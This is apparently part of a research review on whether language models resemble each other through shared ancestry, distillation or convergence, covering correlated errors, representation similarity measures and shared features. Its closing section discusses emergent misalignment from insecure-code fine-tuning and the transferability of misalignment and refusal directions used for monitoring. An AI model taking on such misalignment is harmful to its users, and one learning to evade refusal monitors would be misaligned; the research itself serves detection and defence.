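Convergence can look like descent on trees of this kind, because both make models behave alike. Yax and colleagues used PhyloLM's distances to predict the benchmark scores of model families left out of the fitting, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. The distances therefore reflect ability as well as ancestry. Two unrelated models that are both good at mathematics may continue a proof in the same way and end up close together on the tree.

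LLM DNA defines "evolution" as any change that shifts a model's outputs by less than a set amount, so if two models are similar enough, one counts as having evolved from the other, whatever their history. Wu and colleagues' test also doesn't show whether their method detects descent or only similarity. Two models picked at random usually differ in size, date and ability, which makes them fairly easy to recognize as unrelated. A harder test would use unrelated models that are equally good at the same tasks.

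Using random words as prompts can make convergence a less likely explanation for similar replies. When Wu and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with strings of 100 random words, the classifier's accuracy was 95%, at least as high as before. Training rewards no particular reply to "disdain chapel intention gymnast", so it is unlikely to make unrelated models reply alike. By the likelihood argument, a match on such a reply is better evidence of common ancestry than a match on a mathematics problem. But the result doesn't rule out convergence, because models of similar size might also handle nonsense in similar ways.

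Even a tree that reflects ancestry may not show what a model inherited. Wu and colleagues' map placed Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs near the other Qwen models. DeepSeek-R1 itself was not included, because it has 671 billion parameters and the survey stopped at 70 billion. Someone looking only at the map would see where the Qwen models' weights came from but could easily miss that some had been trained on another model's outputs. The mixed cluster of OPT, Pythia and Falcon is also ambiguous, because their similarity could come from particular web pages that all three corpora contain or from regularities that any large crawl would have.

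### Learning from a competitor's model

Distillation is often legitimate, as an analysis in Just Security points out, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model may violate the competitor's terms of use, so a company that does so has good reason not to disclose it.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the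 core of their development strategy. DeepSeek allegedly used the outputs to train its R1 and V3 models, and Alibaba allegedly used them to improve Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused some of the same companies earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

China objected the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs. But it may be only one of several reasons for their progress, along with their own research.

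The time and money that distillation saved do not show how many mechanisms it passed on. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even ten billion tokens of a competitor's output would be less than 0.1% of that. V3 therefore probably did not get something as basic as its induction heads from an American model, because ordinary text would have produced them anyway. A small amount of distilled text can matter much more in the later stages of training, when a model learns how to reason through a problem or phrase an answer.

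These accusations could also be tested against the models' behavior. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies listed which US models each company targeted. If the list is right and the distillation had a lasting effect, each Chinese model should share more arbitrary habits and mistakes with its alleged teachers than with other models of similar ability.

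### Why mistakes are more revealing

Training rewards correct answers, which is enough to explain why two models both answer a question correctly. A shared mistake is harder to explain this way, because there are usually several wrong answers and nobody designs training to favor one of them. In the likelihood argument, a particular wrong answer has a lower *p* than the right one, so agreeing on it is stronger evidence of a common source.

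But *p* can still be high. Language models learn to predict what people write, and people repeat misconceptions. A model that learned from ordinary text may give a popular wrong answer because its training objective rewarded predicting that answer. If the misconception is common enough to appear in any large collection of human writing, two separate lineages could easily acquire it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face.

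| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agree more often than that | 97.5% | 100% |

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Typical pairs agree on only 60% of the questions both get wrong, so task pressure is a very poor explanation for this match. A shared origin is much more likely, unless the leaderboard's records were mixed up.

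### Accurate models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues used a regression to test which characteristics of a pair of models predict agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the same company had made both models and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. Many models there are fine-tuned versions of others, so a shared architecture can also be a sign of copied weights. Agreement was 5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

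On HELM, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more often, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. Accurate models therefore made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. The regression doesn't account for shared training text or distillation between companies, so this apparent convergence may simply reflect the more accurate models having learned from more of the same web pages.

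Another explanation, which doesn't require inheritance, is that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If a question has three wrong options and two weak models pick among them at random, they will agree a third of the time. If two strong models can each rule out the two least plausible options, they will agree whenever they are both wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

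The other explanation is mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, and two excellent models each disagree with it on 5%. If both models answer the mislabeled questions correctly, more than half of their recorded errors are correct answers that they share. A weaker model makes many more real errors, so mislabeled questions make up a smaller share of its recorded errors. Mistakes in the key could therefore explain some of the trend with accuracy.

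Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took more care to exclude family relations. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. This was meant to prevent distillation or continued training within one company from producing the similarity. Their measure, CAPA, is

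κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities. The chance agreement is the agreement expected if the models were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly. For example, if two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, the chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, κ is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

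κ rose clearly with accuracy on both of the benchmarks they used. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. They also suggest that switching to an architecture like Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. If so, the transformer design is not the main cause, and the remaining suspects are the training data and the task.

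Their comparison makes copied weights a much less likely explanation than in Kim and colleagues' study. Inheritance through data remains possible, because developers at different companies use overlapping web text and may distill one another's models. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Distillation could explain this, since developers often use model-written examples for this tuning, but so could the similar goals toward which they tune their models. CAPA treats all wrong answers as equally tempting, so it doesn't correct for errors that models share because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, either.

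### Writing habits that predict shared errors

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) controlled for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models in their study to estimate how strongly each question draws models to a particular wrong answer. They then measured how much more often the pair failed together than that estimate would predict.

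They wanted to know whether the way two models write predicts how often they share errors on unrelated questions. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and compared the responses with a file compressor. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With *C* as the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

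(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again. They used these distances to correct for differences in how often each character occurs, so that the result would depend mainly on the order of the characters.

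Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the uncertainty interval included zero on six. The excess of shared errors fell by about half, from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, where 0 is the level the baseline predicts.

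This correlation is some evidence for a common source. If shared errors came only from the demands of the benchmark questions, we would have little reason to expect them to track the word order of a joke or a short story. But the evidence is modest. The rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, and it depends on correcting for character frequencies. Without that correction, and controlling only for accuracy, distance was weakly associated with shared errors in the opposite direction.

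Tieman and Markou also did not control for ancestry or training data, so the common source could be copied weights, distillation or similar tuning. Their baseline hides anything that all the models inherited. If every model had learned the same mistake from one web page, the baseline would count it as a tempting answer. Galton's problem also affects their statistics. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, because 703 pairs drawn from 38 models are not 703 independent observations. But this still treats every model as independent, even DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which started from Llama's weights and was trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

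### Four models on 300 writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) argues that models share errors because they learn from the same text. He asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left or developed from pictures. The models answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the questions correctly. All four were wrong on the same 172 questions. If their errors had been independent and every question equally hard, we would have expected them all to be wrong on about five.

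With yes-or-no questions, models that are all wrong must give the same answer, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be with ten options. The pattern of errors is more informative. In 137 of the 172 cases, the models answered that a script has a feature that it lacks according to Fukui's database. For example, they described Thaana, the script of the Maldives, as religious, though it developed for administrative use. Fukui's explanation is that the web contains far more about the sacred uses of unfamiliar scripts than about their everyday uses, and that all four models learned this imbalance.

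The count of 172 partly depends on the answer key. Seventy-five of the errors concern whether a script is used for religion, and Fukui accepts that experts could reasonably disagree about this feature. Without it, 97 shared errors remain, still far more than we would expect if the models erred independently. The key is also questionable for the ancient Egyptian scripts hieratic and demotic, where right-to-left is marked wrong even though Egyptologists generally describe both scripts that way.

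Fukui treats the four models as independent because competing laboratories made them. But if DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from American models, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say, it may have inherited some of these errors. The comparison can't rule this out. It also can't isolate the effect of web text, because it includes no model trained on different text. Another possibility is that the errors are reasonable guesses. If most scripts that are well covered in the training data have religious uses, "yes" is a sensible answer for a script that is barely covered.

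Even if Fukui is right about the cause, these errors would not clearly count as inherited. For centuries, scholars and travelers have described unfamiliar scripts as sacred or pictorial, so a team that gathered its own large collection of human writing would probably end up with the same stereotypes. A mistake that began on one widely copied web page would be much less likely to reappear. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask the same questions of a model whose developers had gathered their text separately and excluded other models' outputs.

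## Internal representations compared across released models

When developers release models' weights, researchers can compare the models' *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that encode inputs and concepts, as well as their answers. If separately developed models encode the same things in similar ways, a new lineage might too, but that depends on why the models are similar. Shared training text and designs can make representations similar, and the way researchers calculate similarity can make them appear so.

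### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph and its caption both come from the same scene. Phillip Isola, the senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world."

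Huh and colleagues propose three pressures toward convergence:

- *Many tasks.* By the contravariance principle, general-purpose models have fewer representations to choose from than specialized ones.
- *Capacity.* If there is a best representation, large models can get closer to it than small ones, and therefore closer to one another.
- *Simplicity bias.* A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple solutions.

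The first pressure comes from the tasks, so it should act on any general-purpose system. The other two apply to a new lineage only if it is also a large network whose training favors simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealized case. A model learns to tell whether two observations, such as two pictures, come from nearby moments or from unrelated ones. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives observations *a* and *b* vectors whose inner product is

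log(*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))) + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures occur together with the same probabilities as the descriptions. A vision model and a language model then learn the same inner products. Real captions break this assumption, since "a dog on a beach" fits countless photographs.

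Representations built from the colors that occur together in images resemble human color perception, and so do those built from the color words that occur together in text. Any large collection of pictures or writing would contain these patterns of co-occurrence, so they count as selection pressure.

More broadly, among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations, and language models that predicted text better had representations more like those of vision models. But the highest similarity between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise. They also acknowledge that researchers prefer systems that imitate people and run well on available chips, which could make models alike for reasons unrelated to any best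 representation. That similarity would come from common descent through shared designs, and a new lineage of models might not share it.

### Two measures of similarity

Since the order of a model's units is arbitrary, researchers don't compare two models' vectors number by number. They compare how each model relates a set of items to one another. Suppose two models represent each of six animals by a single number:

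| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Lion | Jellyfish | Squid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

*Nearest-neighbor overlap* is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbors that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1 the overlap here is 1, because the dog and wolf, the cat and lion, and the jellyfish and squid are each other's nearest neighbors in both models. With *k* = 2 it falls to 0.5, because every animal's second neighbor differs between the models.

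*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. We put each model's vectors into a matrix with one row per item, subtract the mean from each column, and call the results *X* and *Y*. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection and overall size. When each item has a single number, it equals the squared correlation, which is about 0.02 for our animals. The models agree perfectly about nearest neighbors and hardly at all about the overall layout, because Model A puts the cats near the dogs and Model B puts the sea animals there.

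To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model the matching captions. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set *k* = 10.

### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One is width, the number of values in a layer. With a fixed set of items, unrelated wide layers match better by chance than unrelated narrow ones. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for randomly paired items as

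√(*D*₁*D*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of items and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their activity spreads. With 1,024 items, two layers of effective dimension 100 score about 0.10 by chance, and two of dimension 500 score about 0.49. The chance level of neighbor overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 here, however wide the models are.

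Depth also matters, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 scores, and the more scores there are, the higher the best one is likely to be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. They repeat the whole analysis many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and find the score *c* that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. A raw score *s* then becomes

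(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

or zero if *s* is below *c*. They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterward 0.45. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. (The 204 pairs involve only three families of language models, so they are far from independent.)

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models are converging on which items are near one another but not on the distances between them. Its proponents present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two models with the same geometry would also place the same items near one another.

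### Can the correction remove real similarity?

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed the trend. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a chance threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.50 and 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so a rising trend becomes a falling one. Gröger and colleagues take the threshold from the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that produced the best real match.

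This happened in some model families but not all. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language model family | Raw CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, corrected CKA still rose with size in every family. This result is also inconclusive, because they tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and of OpenLLaMA, and scaling the activity differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer for both CKA and neighbor overlap. It is therefore still unclear whether whole geometries converge as models grow.

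*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a global agreement that survives the correction. For each model, the measure joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap rose with model ability, though the trend flattened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbor, so most of this global agreement is local agreement measured another way.

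The local agreement also weakens when there are more candidate neighbors. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, an item may have the same nearest neighbor in both models because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model might place a photo of a car nearest to a car in the same pose, while the language model places its caption nearest to a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the members of each category differently.

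The ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the larger collection is also a stricter test. Shi and colleagues measured how quickly different kinds of pairs fail as the test becomes stricter. By their estimates, doubling the collection lowers the overlap by:

- less than 1% for two Pythia models that differ only in their seed
- about 14% for two vision models
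- about 33% for a vision model and a language model
- 50% for pure chance

Fine-grained agreement therefore held up best between models with the same data and design. We would expect this if shared data and design produce the details, while regularities in the world produce the broad categories. The comparison is not quite fair to the last kind of pair, though, because a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture.

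### Architecture, data or task

If architecture produced most of the similarity, untrained models would be similar too. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. Versions with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. Neighbor overlap was also higher before training (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that a shared architecture makes models alike and that training then reduces the similarity.

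The result shows that a high score need not come from learning. But we can't conclude that the remaining 0.612 comes from architecture, because training may have replaced the original similarity with a different one.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a smaller study, compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, an older Google model. Whether training made the two models more alike depended on the measure. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.81 between the untrained versions and about 0.014 between the trained ones, while neighbor overlap rose with training from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the drop in CKA to a few internal values so large in trained models that they dominate the calculation. Training made these two models more alike by neighbor overlap, whereas it made Usama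 and Chang's models less alike.

The same study suggests that architecture matters more than the developer. Three models that read text from left to right, from Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral AI, had CKA scores of 0.16–0.42 with each other. Their scores with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, were at most 0.11. This is only weak evidence for architectural constraint, because FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective and neighbor overlap did not separate the two groups. In addition, no two of the four models came from the same developer, so the study could not measure how much a shared developer matters.

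Usama and Chang's other results bear more directly on task pressure. CKA was higher on problems that few of the models solved (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), the opposite of what would be expected if the need to solve a problem made models converge. Mathematics showed the reverse pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, whereas questions about science or common sense can be answered in many ways. This explanation fits contravariance well, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

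They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They think language models encode a question in similar ways because their architectures and training text are similar, but turn it into an answer in different ways. They therefore expect findings about induction heads to carry over between models better than findings about late reasoning circuits, though CKA doesn't compare circuits and so doesn't test this.

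*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), which covers dozens of vision models, reports that nearly all of their eventual alignment appears in the first epoch, the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy stops improving. It attributes the alignment to the statistics of the images and to architectural biases rather than to the final solution of the task. Early alignment rules out the last refinements as the main cause, but even one epoch adjusts the weights many times toward the task, so the task could still have contributed. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the early layers stayed closely aligned while the deeper ones diverged, which also suggests that basic input processing is the most widely shared part.

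Two models with identical outputs can have last representations that differ by a linear map, so the geometry of those representations can vary. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress data and then reconstruct it. Without further constraint, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each amount of data reached the required similarity in neighbors, distances or CKA. With *weight decay*, a slight shrinking of the weights that many training recipes include, the runs agreed reliably once they had enough data.

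Some of the similarity between released models may therefore come from a common training recipe, and a new lineage trained with a different recipe might perform the same task using representations with a different geometry.

### Shared features that affect predictions

Similar activity matters more for safety if models use it in the same way. In one test, Usama and Chang looked in models' activity for information about whether their answers would be correct. A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers, so the models shared it but mostly did not rely on it.

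In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) looked for features that models both share and use. They trained one sparse autoencoder for four models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same dictionary of features. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. Its features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as features learned separately and then matched.

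They then replaced one layer's activity with its reconstruction from the shared features while the model predicted text. For comparison, they measured how much worse the predictions became when they fixed that layer's activity at its average. The shared features avoided 95.7% of this loss, compared with 96.3% for separate dictionaries. Together, the shared features carry nearly all the information that later layers use, but this does not show that any single feature has the same effect in all four models.

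The training method also pushes the models toward a common dictionary, because it rewards features from one model that help reconstruct the activity of another. It could hardly have worked so well if the models had little in common, but we can't tell from the result whether the similarity comes from the same web text or from language in general. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these particular models can share a dictionary. They could also add further models by training a new encoder and decoder while leaving the dictionary unchanged. Researchers might do the same for a new lineage and keep the existing descriptions of features, but only once they can run the new system.

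A mapping can capture a correspondence between two models' internal activity but have no detectable effect when used to steer one of them. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activity into another's. For all three pairs of left-to-right models, the translated activity identified the correct question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated activity into the second model while that model generated text, the text shifted detectably toward the original question in only one of the three pairs. Each pair had 30 trials, so a weak effect in the other two could have gone unnoticed.

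### Misalignment and refusal

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly much more broadly, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful advice on other subjects. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether four model families represent this change in the same way. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code, then compared each model's internal activity with that of its original on 115 prompts unrelated to coding. In every family, the average difference gave a direction in the model's internal space that separated the fine-tuned model from the original almost perfectly.

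Syed then used a linear map to transfer each direction to the other models. Gemma's direction separated Ministral's activity with 90% accuracy and Llama's with 87%. Qwen's direction reached 23% in Gemma, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The causal tests gave weaker support for a shared mechanism. Subtracting a model's own direction removed unwanted code from between 21 and 51 of its 115 answers. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same strength did far less, but in Gemma the result depended on which random direction Syed tried. Directions from another model family also helped in six of twelve cases, by 13 to 46 answers, but in those cases random or unrelated directions worked about as well. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models share a specific mechanism for misalignment. Syed also measured misalignment by whether code appeared in answers to ordinary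 questions, which is very different from harmful advice.

Since all four models had the same fine-tuning examples and nearly the same settings, a match between their directions could reflect that common training. The failures are more informative, because they show that even nearly identical fine-tuning did not give the models interchangeable directions. Presumably the models already organized their activity differently before fine-tuning.

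Released models learned to refuse harmful requests under less uniform conditions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a single direction governs refusal in text conversations with models from five families. The study found that the direction had a clear causal role in Command-R and a weaker one in Mistral and Llama, but found no such role in Qwen or Gemma. All five refused between 44% and 76% of the study's harmful requests, so they share the function but not this way of carrying it out. However, the researchers selected one direction at one layer of each model and may have missed a similar mechanism elsewhere in Qwen or Gemma.

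Training on ordinary text does little to make a model refuse requests. Developers add most of this behavior in *post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their similar aims and shared examples could explain why refusal is so common, even if pretraining creates no pressure toward it. A new lineage trained for another purpose might not refuse at all.

To find out how much post-training determines the mechanism, researchers could give several base models the same refusal training and give copies of one base model different kinds of refusal training. If the mechanism varied mainly with the training, its presence in today's models would mostly reflect their developers' current practices. If it varied mainly with the base model, a refusal monitor would need retesting on every new lineage, even one with identical post-training.
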